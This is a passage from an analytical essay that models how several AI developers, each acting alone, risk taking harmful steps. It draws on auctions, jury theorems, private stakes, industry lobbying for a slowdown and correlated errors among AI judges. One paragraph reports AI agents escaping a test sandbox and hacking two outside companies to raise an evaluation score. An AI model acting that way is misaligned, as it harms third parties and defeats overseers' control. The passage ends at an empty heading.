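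Later experiments had similar results. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* used larger juries than earlier work and found that people vote strategically, but generally less than the theory predicts. Li and Suzuki (2015), in *Jury Voting without Objective Probability*, found that people still voted strategically when they were not told how reliable their evidence was. This matters for AI because no developer knows the error rate of its own judgment about a new model.

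These experiments show that ordinary people can grasp the reasoning, at least roughly, but not that a company's leaders would apply it unprompted. An experimenter tells each juror how the votes combine, whereas a developer first has to notice that it is in this kind of situation. The stakes in a laboratory are also small, and it is unclear whether higher stakes would make people more careful or more attached to their own view.

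### Evidence from oil leases

The best evidence about companies probably comes from the American government's sales of offshore drilling rights. *Empirical Implications of Equilibrium Bidding in First-Price, Symmetric, Common Value Auctions* (Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter, 2003) studied 1,260 tracts off Texas and Louisiana that received bids between 1954 and 1970. Before bidding, companies could survey a tract with seismic equipment but could not drill it, so they had roughly equal information. They interpreted it very differently. The second-highest bid averaged only about 56% of the highest.

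The researchers used production records up to 1991 to estimate what each tract turned out to be worth, and compared this with the bids of the 12 largest bidders. For bids of a given size, the tracts won were worth less on average than all the tracts bid on. This gap, the winner's curse, averaged $2.7 million (in 1982 dollars) for tracts with at most six large potential bidders and $6.1 million for tracts with more.

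Most of the companies allowed for the winner's curse. The average winning bid was $6.2 million for a tract worth $10.5 million after drilling costs and royalties, and profits were about the same on tracts with few and many potential bidders. If companies had ignored the curse, profits should have been much lower where competition was strong. Hendricks and colleagues also tested and rejected a model in which each company values a tract from its own survey alone, the auction equivalent of the naive rule.

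On the less competitive tracts, the companies seem to have overestimated the value when they bid more than about $1 million. Texaco was a clear exception among the large bidders because it failed to allow for the winner's curse. It also bid more than the average value of the tracts it bid on, which is worse than following the naive rule.

This is good evidence that large companies can learn to discount their own optimism. But the oil companies had unusually good conditions for learning. They bid on hundreds of similar tracts, the government announced every bid and who made it, and drilling eventually showed who had been right. A company that overpaid also lost its own money. Frontier AI developers make far fewer decisions of any one kind, and each new model differs from the last. They seldom learn what a rival thought of a step it did not take, and much of the harm from a mistake would fall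 on other people.

Texaco's case also shows why good average behaviour is not enough. A careless bidder in an auction mostly hurts itself, and the other companies can still make money from other tracts. Careful AI developers would not be protected from a careless rival in this way.

### The record of lone actors

A different objection is that lone action has often turned out well, so people should not try to escape the curse at all. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* makes this argument against the principle of conformity, which Bostrom and colleagues propose as a remedy. The principle holds that actors who want to serve the common good should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the curse. The essay lists people who did much good by acting alone, including Ignaz Semmelweis, the physician who urged doctors to wash their hands, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer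 who treated a missile warning as a false alarm. It also points out that Bostrom and colleagues admitted, in the 2013 version of their paper, that the principle could be taken to mean that Galileo should have obeyed the Church.

The essay's explanation is that many other forces already hold people back. Most people conform by habit and stay loyal to their group. Societies punish dissenters, sometimes with prison or death but more often by withholding money and promotion. Finding a better way of doing things is also hard. A general principle of conformity would add to these forces, so the essay recommends arguing about the specific harms of a proposed action instead.

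Bostrom and colleagues raised the objection themselves, using the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. Most of Ellsberg's colleagues with access to the documents presumably thought that leaking them was wrong. Bostrom and his coauthors reply that the good record of lone actors may be an illusion, because their successes may have been rarer than their failures but more dramatic and therefore easier to remember. They add that in a case like Ellsberg's, the principle might give a different answer if outsiders had a say as well as the people with access.

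They also argue that the curse can be real even if it has done more good than harm. If scholars in the past were far too deferential, a tendency towards lone action would have helped correct this. But that deference has weakened since the Enlightenment, and scientists now win prizes for being original and being first, so the same tendency could be harmful today.

The historical record is evidence of how good such steps usually are, which is one of the things a careful developer has to know. If the steps available to five developers were worth +1 on average, about 84% of them would be beneficial, and the best threshold would fall from 1.13 to about 0.7, still well above zero. A good record is therefore a reason for a developer to lower its threshold, but it still has to account for what the others' restraint implies. The objection does count against a fixed rule. If all steps were worth either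 +1 or −1, the naive rule would give better results than a fixed threshold of 1.13 once more than about nine in ten steps were good.

Some of the essay's examples also fall outside the model. Harriet Tubman led enslaved people to freedom, and the officials who opposed her did not share her aims, so their opposition was not evidence that she had misjudged the common good.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes an exception for areas that call for particular caution, such as sharing weapons technology. It argues that people widely understand the harms in these areas, and that altruists acting alone are at most a minor part of the problem. Frontier AI doesn't fit this exception well, because informed people disagree so widely about the harms that a well-meaning developer could easily conclude that a dangerous step was safe.

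## The case that private stakes matter more than error

If altruists acting alone cause only a small part of the problem, developers that proceed for their own gain may cause most of it. A company with the best model wins customers and investors, and its leaders gain influence over a technology they expect to reshape the world. Such a company could correctly judge that a step would harm the public and still take it.

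### Adding a private stake to the model

Let B be a developer's private stake, meaning what the developer gains or loses by taking the step, apart from the effect on the common good. B has the same units as the true value, so a developer with a stake of 0.5 would accept 0.5 of public harm in return for its own gain. The size of B therefore depends on how much the developer cares about the public as well as how much money it stands to make.

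The developer now acts if its estimate plus B is above zero, which lowers its threshold from 0 to −B. Its chance of acting is

p = 1 − F(−V* − B).

At a true value of −1, a stake of 0.5 raises one developer's chance of acting from 15.9% to 30.9%, and a stake of 1 raises it to 50%.

| Private stake | One developer alone | Five developers, one with the stake | Five developers, all with the stake |
|---|---|---|---|
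| −1 | 2.3% | 51.0% | 10.9% |
| 0 | 15.9% | 57.8% | 57.8% |
| 0.5 | 30.9% | 65.4% | 84.2% |
| 1 | 50.0% | 74.9% | 96.9% |
| 2 | 84.1% | 92.1% | 99.99% |

Giving one of five public-spirited developers a private stake of 1 raises the group's chance of taking the harmful step from 57.8% to about 75%. That is a large increase, but honest error alone would lead at least one of the other four to take the step 49.9% of the time.

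Private stakes also undo the benefit of careful reasoning. If five careful developers with a threshold of 1.13 each add a stake of 1.13 to their estimates, the stake cancels the threshold and the chance of the harmful step rises from 8.0% back to 57.8%.

The extra steps may encourage more steps later. In a working paper for the Global Priorities Institute, Pitsuwan models generations that share a risky technology. Each generation keeps the benefits of its experiments while everyone bears the costs. Each experiments too much, and an experiment that ends without a catastrophe makes the next generation more willing to experiment. A developer with a large stake could have the same effect on its rivals if it went first and nothing went wrong.

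### Telling error from interest

Better information would reduce the harm caused by error but not the harm caused by private interest. A developer with a stake below 1 becomes less likely to take a step worth −1 as it learns more about the step. A developer with a stake above 1 becomes more likely to take it, because its private gain exceeds the harm and only an overly pessimistic estimate would have held it back.

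| Spread of the developer's errors | Stake 0 | Stake 0.5 | Stake 1 | Stake 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 30.9% | 50% | 69.1% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 50% | 84.1% |
| 0.25 | under 0.01% | 2.3% | 50% | 97.7% |

Strong evidence of danger could reveal whether a developer was proceeding by mistake or for private gain. The developer would likely stop if it had misjudged the danger, but continue if it was acting for gain.

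Strong evidence did appear in July 2026. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes how OpenAI's agents escaped a locked testing environment and hacked at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to improve their score on a cybersecurity evaluation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident forced the company to pause its training, which is how a developer with a modest stake would react. But the pause did not last, and by October OpenAI had moved from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6. OpenAI may have fixed the problem and honestly judged the later steps to be safe, in which case continuing is not evidence of a large stake.

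Amodei's September essay is more revealing because it gives his own estimate. He writes that developers must slow the pace at which they improve AI, and that an extra year or two spent on safety could greatly reduce the risk. But he commits Anthropic to only one step on its own, which is giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. He leaves limits on the pace to coordination among companies and then among countries. A developer following the naive rule would slow down as soon as it judged its own pace harmful, so that rule does not describe Anthropic. Either the company has a private stake in keeping up, or it thinks slowing down alone would achieve little.

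### Whether developers bear the risk themselves

An exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum in May 2025 covered both possibilities. In *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, Sharpe (2025) argued that humanity could choose not to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. Sharpe thought people in the industry might privately agree that racing ahead was madness, but that nobody wanted to urge caution while others raced.

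Matthew Barnett disagreed in the comments. He relied on a model by the economist Chad Jones, in which the people who enjoy faster growth also face the risk of extinction. The best choice in that model is to stop when more growth is no longer worth the added risk. An AI that destroyed the world would kill the engineers and investors who built it and make their billions of dollars in shares worthless. The main benefits, such as higher incomes and medical breakthroughs, would also reach everyone. Barnett concluded that a company's private calculation already includes much of the public one, and that companies race because they estimate the risks and benefits differently. In the model's terms, this means B is small and most of the disagreement is about V*.

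This argument works well for benefits that everyone shares. Suppose a step would give each person benefits worth a 1% risk of death, but the true risk is 2%. Nobody should want it, including the developer's staff. But an executive who would also gain a fortune and a place in history might accept a 3% risk, and would then go ahead even with a perfect understanding of the danger. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* makes a similar point about timing, which is that a person can enjoy the benefits first if the danger lies far enough in the future.

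Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a more commercial version of Barnett's argument in September 2026. According to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026), he wrote that every lab has the incentive to move at a safe pace and that companies face "significant liability" if their models cause harm. Liability gives a developer a negative stake in taking the step. If the step cost each of the five developers an expected 1.13 in damages and lost business, they would behave like the careful developers with a threshold of 1.13.

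But a company cannot pay out more than it owns. *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)*, an essay on the same forum, values OpenAI and Anthropic at about $900 billion each. Amodei fears that within 6–12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A company worth $900 billion could in principle pay for that. If the damage were a hundred times greater, its owners would still lose no more than their stake, so liability is weakest for the catastrophes that people worry about most.

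### Counting only the added risk

Another participant in the forum exchange replied to Barnett that a company facing competitors counts only the risk that a step adds to what its rivals are already doing. The private gain from being slightly ahead, meanwhile, can be the difference between large profits and bankruptcy. Each company then accepts a little more danger than the last, which raises the level that the others treat as normal.

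In the five-developer example, suppose one developer knows that the step is worth −1, while its four rivals follow the naive rule and have no private stakes. The chance that all four rivals hold back is only 50.1%, so by taking the step the informed developer adds an expected harm of only 0.50. It will proceed if its private stake is above that amount. The stake would have to exceed 0.84 with one rival, but only 0.04 with nineteen. The test for telling error from interest has to allow for this, since a fairly small stake can look like a large one when rivals are likely to act.

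Error and private stakes therefore reinforce each other. The knowledgeable developer has a stake of 0.6, less than the full harm of 1, so it would hold back if it trusted its rivals to do the same, but it proceeds because they might make an honest mistake.

More competitors do not always make things worse. Polborn (2025) starts from the American and German nuclear programmes of 1942 and models players who compete for a prize by choosing how much dangerous activity to undertake. They all choose the same level even if they value the prize differently, and the most reckless player alone determines which levels are possible. The danger arises once there is a second competitor, but adding more makes the players less reckless, probably because each has a smaller chance of winning. Which model fits AI better depends on whether the gain goes mostly to one winner or to every company that keeps up.

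Barnett replied that most executives are not seeking that kind of dominance. He granted that Elon Musk fears powerful AI in the hands of rivals, but thought that Sundar Pichai of Google and Satya Nadella of Microsoft want ordinary profits and market share, which would not justify a high risk of destroying themselves. This is reasonable for an executive who believes the risk is high, but Barnett's opponent thought that many executives with ordinary business motives don't believe in such powerful AI. For them, both the low estimate of the risk and the private stake favor going ahead with development.

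### Why companies might lobby for restraint

Barnett also proposed a test of whether companies prefer restraint and race only because others do. If so, they would lobby for measures that slowed everyone, while moving as fast as they could in the meantime. He knew of no such lobbying in 2025, and took this as a sign that the companies did not want a much slower pace.

Whether a company would lobby for a general slowdown depends on where its private gain comes from. Suppose it gains 1.5 by taking a step alone, all of it from customers who leave its rivals. If all five companies take the step, none wins customers from the others, and each is left with the harm of 1. Every company would then welcome a binding agreement to hold back, although each would also gain by breaking it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which is what Axios calls the AI race. If the 1.5 were instead new income that each company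 would earn even if all of them proceeded, each would come out 0.5 ahead, and none would ask for an agreement. Lobbying for a general slowdown is therefore a sign that much of the gain comes from taking rivals' customers.

The lobbying began about a year after Barnett wrote. In June 2026 Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. In July more than 1,200 employees of the leading companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI research. They wrote that each company and country faced "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. The blogger thezvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and reproduces a rough count in which 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with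 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with the White House.

Signatories gave up little by signing, because the statement did not yet ask any company to slow down. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes a policy expert who had talked to many of the signatories and said they wanted the option of a pause but not a pause itself.

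Amodei's essay of September 12 went further by calling for a slowdown. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed it within nine hours. Staff of Musk's company SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, had been conspicuously missing from the July statement. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that OpenAI had promised days earlier to advocate international rules on when development should slow or stop, even if those rules held back its own models.

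The companies asked for measures that would slow everyone and kept releasing new models while they waited, which by Barnett's own test counts against his view. His explanation still has some support, because the companies' estimates had also changed. Amodei writes that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, and that faster progress and the Hugging Face incident of summer 2026 changed his mind. Changed estimates can explain when the lobbying started, but not why companies that think the pace is dangerous want their rivals bound before they slow down themselves.

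Competition easily explains that, but so does a worry about who would take the lead, which even a developer with no private stake could have. In the thread under *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that an American slowdown without a firm international agreement would narrow the gap with other countries and leave less room to pause when it mattered most. Another commenter replied that a pause might instead give the rival a long enough lead to be careful, or might slow the rival too if it was copying the leader. Amodei shares Shulman's concern and would limit any slowdown among democracies to the length of their lead over China.

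### Whether the calls serve their authors

Many critics think that calls for a slowdown are themselves self-interested. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes Amodei's concern is genuine but argues that all his proposals benefit Anthropic, which is winning the race and already does the testing it wants the government to require. In January, Fortune (2026) pointed out that the remedies in an earlier essay by Amodei also suited Anthropic's market position, though it did not accuse him of insincerity. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they refused, he wrote, people would know this was a bid for regulatory capture, an attempt to shape the rules for their own benefit.

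Four customers made a similar charge in court, claiming that the September endorsements formed an illegal agreement that would make AI subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They object to rivals agreeing on the pace among themselves, but not to a company slowing down by itself. They also accept that companies may ask Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

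A slowdown could help a leader by preserving its lead, and Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". But *unit economics vs the singularity*, another forum essay, argues that if progress slows, AI companies may have to compete on price, because customers can switch easily and rivals can train cheaper models on the outputs of better ones. A leader that charges high prices because it has the best model might then lose more from a slowdown than a company that is behind. It is hard to say which effect would be larger.

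Sacks's dare would not separate sincere companies from self-interested ones either, because a company could sincerely want everyone to stop and still refuse to stop alone. The developer with a stake of 1 has four public-spirited rivals. If it renounced a step worth −1, the group's chance of taking the step would fall from 74.9% to 49.9%, which would prevent an expected harm of 0.25. But the developer would give up an expected private gain of 0.5, since it would otherwise have taken the step half the time.

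Opponents of a slowdown have interests too. *You Know Who Doesn't Want the AI Race to Slow Down* (Barmann, 2026) accuses Zuckerberg of trying to protect Meta's chance to catch up. *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, told CNBC the industry's change of mind was responsible and not self-interested, though Microsoft had not publicly accepted the proposal. When each side would profit from its own position, that profit is weak evidence of which side is right about the risk.

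People who act against their interests provide better evidence. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the July statement, although Zuckerberg later rejected a coordinated slowdown. Altman said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do, though a company may have other reasons to delay. Anthropic kept preparing to go public, which Karpf takes as a sign that Amodei's worry comes second to his commercial ambitions.

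### Leaders and laggards

OpenAI and Anthropic earn nearly all their money from AI, while Google and Meta also have large advertising businesses. If a company with no other income falls behind, its customers can leave and its investors may stop paying for the next model. Karpf notes that Anthropic had just had two consecutive profitable quarters and was telling investors that its potential market was worth $30 trillion. A long delay to its next model shortly before a share sale could be very expensive, so it can have a large stake even when it is in the lead.

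Meta can survive without leading in AI, but it has spent heavily to catch up. Forlini (2026) writes in *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier* that the company plans $145 billion in capital spending for 2026, about twice the 2025 figure, and needs to justify it. Meta hopes to earn the money back partly through subscriptions to its Muse assistant at $20 or $100 a month. A company that is behind may also gain more from each new model than the leader, because the leader's new model partly replaces sales of its old one.

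Meta's case is a small test of whether being behind lowers a company's threshold. In July 2026 Zuckerberg said that Meta's work on AI agents was going more slowly than he had hoped (Wheatley, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta's agentic AI efforts aren't progressing as fast*). He rejected a coordinated slowdown in September and again in October, when he said that Meta had reached the frontier. If he had opposed it only because Meta was behind, catching up should have softened his view. But a month is a short time for a chief executive to reverse a public position, and Meta still had to justify its spending. Zuckerberg also says that Meta held back Muse for several months to make it safe, without asking anyone else to do the same, so his opposition to an agreement does not prove that Meta's own threshold is low.

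The closeness of the race probably matters more than a company's place in it. A six-month delay would take the lead from a company two months ahead, but not from one two years ahead. A laggard with a low threshold for acting adds no risk to a step it cannot yet take, but it can add a lot once it catches up. If four public-spirited developers can take a step worth −1 and a fifth arrives with a private stake of 1, the chance that at least one of them takes it rises from 49.9% to 74.9%.

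Forlini calls Meta a possible "weakest link" whose refusal could prevent any slowdown. The model partly supports this. If the other four developers renounced the step and only the one with a stake of 1 could still take it, the chance that someone takes it would still fall from 74.9% to 50%. With a stake of 2, it would fall only from 92.1% to 84.1%, so four companies would have given up their own gains for a small reduction.

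## Errors that developers share

In the five-developer example, each company's mistakes are independent of the others'. Real developers train similar systems, hire from the same pool of researchers and read the same papers, so when one underrates a danger, the others probably tend to underrate it too. This weakens the curse, because five companies that think alike have fewer separate chances to make a mistake. But it also reduces what they could gain by comparing their judgments.

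### A common part and a separate part

A simple way to model this is to split each developer's error into a part that all five share and a part of its own:

d = √ρ × c + √(1 − ρ) × e.

Here c is the error all developers share, and e is the developer's own error, independent of everyone else's. Both are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The error correlation, ρ, runs from 0, where the developers share no error, to 1, where they all make the same error. The square roots keep the standard deviation of each developer's total error at 1 for any value of ρ. Changing ρ therefore changes only how much the developers' mistakes overlap, and each developer still has a 15.9% chance of wrongly taking a step worth −1.

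Suppose the correlation between developers' errors, ρ, is 0.5. If the common error is one standard deviation on the optimistic side, each developer has a 33.9% chance of proceeding, and the chance that at least one of the five proceeds is 87.4%. If it is one standard deviation on the pessimistic side, these chances fall to 0.8% and 3.9%. Averaged over all possible common errors, the chance that at least one proceeds is 41.4%, compared with 57.8% when errors are independent.

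The chance falls because the same average number of mistakes is concentrated in fewer occasions. On average, 0.79 of the five developers wrongly judge the step to be good, whatever the correlation. When at least one developer makes this mistake, the average number who make it is 1.4 if errors are independent and 2.6 if their correlation is 0.8. One developer is enough to cause the harm, so the additional mistakes don't change the outcome.

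If each developer's overall chance of holding back stays at 0.841, a common error cannot lower the chance that all five hold back. Let q be the chance that a developer holds back, given the common error. If the developers' remaining errors are independent, all five hold back with probability q^5. The average of a fifth power is never smaller than the fifth power of the average, so the chance that all five hold back is at least 0.841^5, the figure for independent errors. Slepian's inequality (1962) covers cases where some developers are more alike than others. If errors are normally distributed and their spreads stay the same, raising the correlation between any two developers' errors cannot lower the chance that everyone holds back.

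| Error correlation | At least one of five takes a step worth −1 | A majority wrongly favours it | The average estimate wrongly favours it | Nobody takes a step worth +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.8% | 3.1% | 1.3% | 0.01% |
| 0.2 | 51.1% | 6.3% | 4.8% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 41.4% | 10.6% | 9.8% | 1.5% |
| 0.8 | 30.5% | 14.0% | 13.8% | 5.3% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |

A moderate correlation between developers' errors weakens the curse only a little in a group of five. At 0.2 the curse is nearly as strong as with independent errors, and even at 0.8 the group takes the harmful step about twice as often as a lone developer would. Correlation reduces the risk more in larger groups. With twenty developers, a correlation of 0.5 lowers the chance that at least one takes the harmful step from 96.8% with independent errors to about 65%.

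### What pooling loses

A majority vote helps less as the developers' errors become more correlated. At a correlation of 0.8, a vote among the five developers cuts the chance of the harmful step only from 30.5% to 14.0%. At a correlation of 1, the vote makes no difference because all five developers reach the same judgment.

Averaging the estimates has the same weakness. The average of n estimates whose errors have correlation ρ is as accurate as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent estimates. Averaging five developers' estimates is therefore equivalent to averaging about 1.7 independent estimates if the correlation is 0.5, and about 1.2 if it is 0.8.

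Correlation also affects careful developers who wait for an estimate above 1.13, the best threshold for five developers with independent errors. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that at least one of them takes a step worth −1 falls from 8.0% to 6.3%, but the chance that at least one takes a step worth +1 falls from 94.9% to 79%. With identical errors, they take the good step 45% of the time. The curse is then gone, and the best threshold is zero, as it is for a lone developer. A company that knows how many rivals it has, but not how correlated their errors are, could therefore easily be too cautious.

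### Correlation and shared bias

Correlated errors still average zero over many steps, because the developers overrate some steps together and underrate others together. A shared bias, where all of them err in the same direction on average, has a very different effect.

Suppose all five developers share an optimistic bias of 0.5 and their errors are otherwise independent. The chance that at least one takes a step worth −1 then rises from 57.8% to 84.2%, the same as if each had a private stake of 0.5. With the same bias and an error correlation of 0.5, the chance is still about 65%, so a fairly small shared bias can outweigh the protection from a fairly large correlation.

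Voting is a poor defence against a shared bias. With the optimistic lean of 0.5 and otherwise independent errors, a majority of the five favours the harmful step 17.5% of the time, compared with 3.1% without the lean. Bostrom and colleagues recommend majority voting partly because it tends to reduce systematic bias in the group, but they add that individual biases must be at least partly independent.

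The people who chose to found frontier AI companies expected the technology to do good. This self-selection could bias every company in the same way, even if the companies had little to do with each other afterwards.

In a single decision, such as whether to start a particular training run, a common error of +0.5 has the same result as a standing bias of +0.5. The two differ over many decisions, because common errors cancel out while a bias persists. Developers that could survive their mistakes and learn from them would eventually discover a bias, but a catastrophic mistake could come first.

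### What jury theorems add

Condorcet's jury theorem assumes independent votes, and later work relaxed this. Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different?*, restate a theorem that Krishna Ladha proved in 1992, which needs only the correlations between pairs of voters. Let p be the voters' average chance of being right, and let d = n(p − ½). Let σ² be the variance of the number of correct votes, which grows as the votes become more correlated. The chance that a majority is right is then at least

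d² / (σ² + d²).

For five developers who are each right 84.1% of the time, the theorem guarantees a correct majority at least 81% of the time if their votes are independent, and at least 59% if each pair of votes has a correlation of 0.5. The true figure for independent votes is 96.9%, so the guarantee is too loose to be very informative for a group this small. The theorem is more useful for large groups, where it implies that majorities can become very reliable without full independence, provided the average correlation is low enough.

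How low the correlation between developers' errors must be for a vote to be reliable depends on the size of the group. *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato 2017) shows that a suitable voting rule reaches the right answer in a very large group if the average covariance between voters becomes small as the group grows. That condition fails if developers share an error that persists as the group grows. For a step worth −1 and an error correlation of 0.5, a majority of five developers is wrong 10.6% of the time, and the rate for an infinitely large group is still 7.9%.

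In those 7.9% of cases, the common error is so large that each developer is more likely to be wrong than right. Adding voters then makes the majority more likely to be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) treats this as a basic tension in the subject, since people who may be good judges in general are often bad judges in the particular circumstances that mislead everybody.

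According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who never meet or copy one another can still make correlated errors because they share evidence, concepts or methods. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that this is normal in courtrooms and on many expert panels. Condorcet's assumption requires each juror to have separate access to the truth, but real jurors see the same evidence. If that evidence is misleading, adding jurors cannot correct the error.

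Arrhenius and Markström also point out that negative correlations make a majority more reliable, and they ask whether a jury could be chosen to produce them, for example by including people with different moral outlooks. But when each actor can proceed alone, negative correlations make it more likely that someone takes a harmful step. If no two of the five developers ever overrated the same harmful step, their chances of a mistake would add up, and one of them would take the step 79% of the time, the highest rate possible given their individual chances of error.

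### Shared staff, papers and tests

Staff who move between AI companies carry their methods and assumptions with them. Former OpenAI employees, including Amodei, founded Anthropic, so two of the leading developers share part of their history. But these moves can also make companies less alike, even though they draw on the same people. If people leave a company because they think it is too careless and join one they think is safer, each company ends up with staff who agree with it.

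Staff at several rival companies signed the July 2026 employee statement about the dangers of automated research, which suggests that they share a common view. But Anthropic's staff signed at about five times the rate of Google DeepMind's, according to a rough count that thezvi reproduced, which hints that views also differ by company. This gap is a weak measure of what the staff believed, because some of it may reflect how each employer felt about the statement.

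Researchers from different developers also write the literature on AI risk together. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes the dangers of many AI systems interacting. Its long list of authors includes several people from Google DeepMind, at least one each from Anthropic and Meta, and one from Apollo Research, which tests AI models. The report states that authorship does not imply that an author or their employer endorses every claim. Still, researchers who write together have probably settled on similar concepts and similar lists of dangers, so all of their employers may miss a danger that isn't on those lists.

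In the same report, Hammond and colleagues identify a gap of this kind, which is that companies develop and test AI systems in isolation although the systems will soon interact with one another. If every developer tests its model alone, they will all tend to miss dangers that arise only when models interact. Five clean test results would then be much weaker evidence of safety than they appear.

Outside evaluators could make errors more alike by giving several developers the same tests. This can make a harmful step less likely. Suppose all five developers replace their own estimates with one evaluator's. If the evaluator is no more accurate than they were, the chance that someone takes a step worth −1 falls from 57.8% to 15.9%, because only one judgment remains. If the evaluator's error spread is half as large as theirs, the chance falls to 2.3%. But if the evaluator overestimates the step's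 value by 1 on average, because its tests cannot detect a certain danger, the chance is 50%, and no developer has an independent estimate that would reveal the problem.

Five equally accurate evaluators with different methods could do better or worse than one, depending on whether their clients share what they learn before anyone acts. If each evaluator reported only to its own client and the clients followed the naive rule, the chance would return to 57.8%. If the clients averaged the five reports and acted on the result, it would be 1.3%.

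### AI models that make the same mistakes

Developers increasingly use AI models to test and judge other models, and there is much better evidence about models' errors than about executives' errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared 130 models from a public leaderboard on two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions. Accurate models agree more often because they are right more often, so the paper introduced a measure that removes this effect. The measure is zero when two models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and it rises as they choose the same wrong answers more often.

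Goel and colleagues sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. The study covered only multiple-choice answers, and the researchers say the longer answers people use in practice will need new measures.

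They also found that models acting as judges give higher marks to models that resemble them. In one case, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of those from a Llama model that was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions. If each developer uses its existing model to check its next one, developers could all share a bias towards their own work, even if different companies' models had nothing in common.

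Other studies found similar overlaps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, though the two have no publicly known connection. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of the 15 was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

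*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that the errors of nine AI judges had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. In about half of the confusions on these items, the judges saw a contradiction where there was none, although contradictions made up only 16.5% of the correct labels. The judges therefore seem to have had a shared bias as well as correlated errors.

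Forecasts of real events are closer to what a developer has to judge. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all old models by then, for the probability of 568 events on the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77. Removing questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made almost no difference. All three models also overestimated how often the answer would be "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points.

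Spiro contrasts the 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but the comparison is loose because that range comes from an earlier paper in which people answered different questions. The method also produces high correlations almost automatically, because it defines error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for everyone. Two excellent forecasters who both gave a 50% chance to each of a series of coin tosses would have perfectly correlated errors, though neither had misjudged anything. Whether the model should count this luck as error depends on what its true value means. If it means what actually happens, then events that nobody could foresee create an error that everyone shares.

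Taken at face value, the two figures would matter a good deal for developers. If the correlation between five developers' errors is 0.2, in the middle of the human range, there is a 51% chance that at least one of them takes a step worth −1. If they relied instead on the judgment of AI models that were equally accurate but had an error correlation of 0.77, that chance would fall to 32%, but the chance that a majority was wrong would rise from 6.3% to 13.7%.

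If each developer averaged its own estimate with that of its AI model, and the model's errors were unrelated to the developer's, the chance of the harmful step would fall to about 24%. But the errors may be related. Spiro found that before ChatGPT, human forecasters and the models tended to err in the same subject areas, with a correlation of 0.87. This is only suggestive, because it rests on just five subject areas, but models could plausibly learn human misconceptions from human writing.

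Goel and colleagues and Spiro studied models that answered exam questions or forecast public events from a short description, not company leaders. A chief executive deciding on a training run has confidential test results, advisers and commercial pressures, and is estimating the net effect of a step that nobody has taken before. The models' errors would affect such decisions only if the people in charge relied on the models.

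Spiro tested whether language models had influenced human forecasters, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch. The forecasts on Metaculus moved towards what the models would later predict, but they also moved towards the truth, which explained the change. Any remaining influence was too small to detect, though the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. The forecasters were also unusually skilled and more accurate than any of the three models. An executive who asks a model about an unfamiliar danger might defer to it more than they did.

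### Whether open disagreement proves independence

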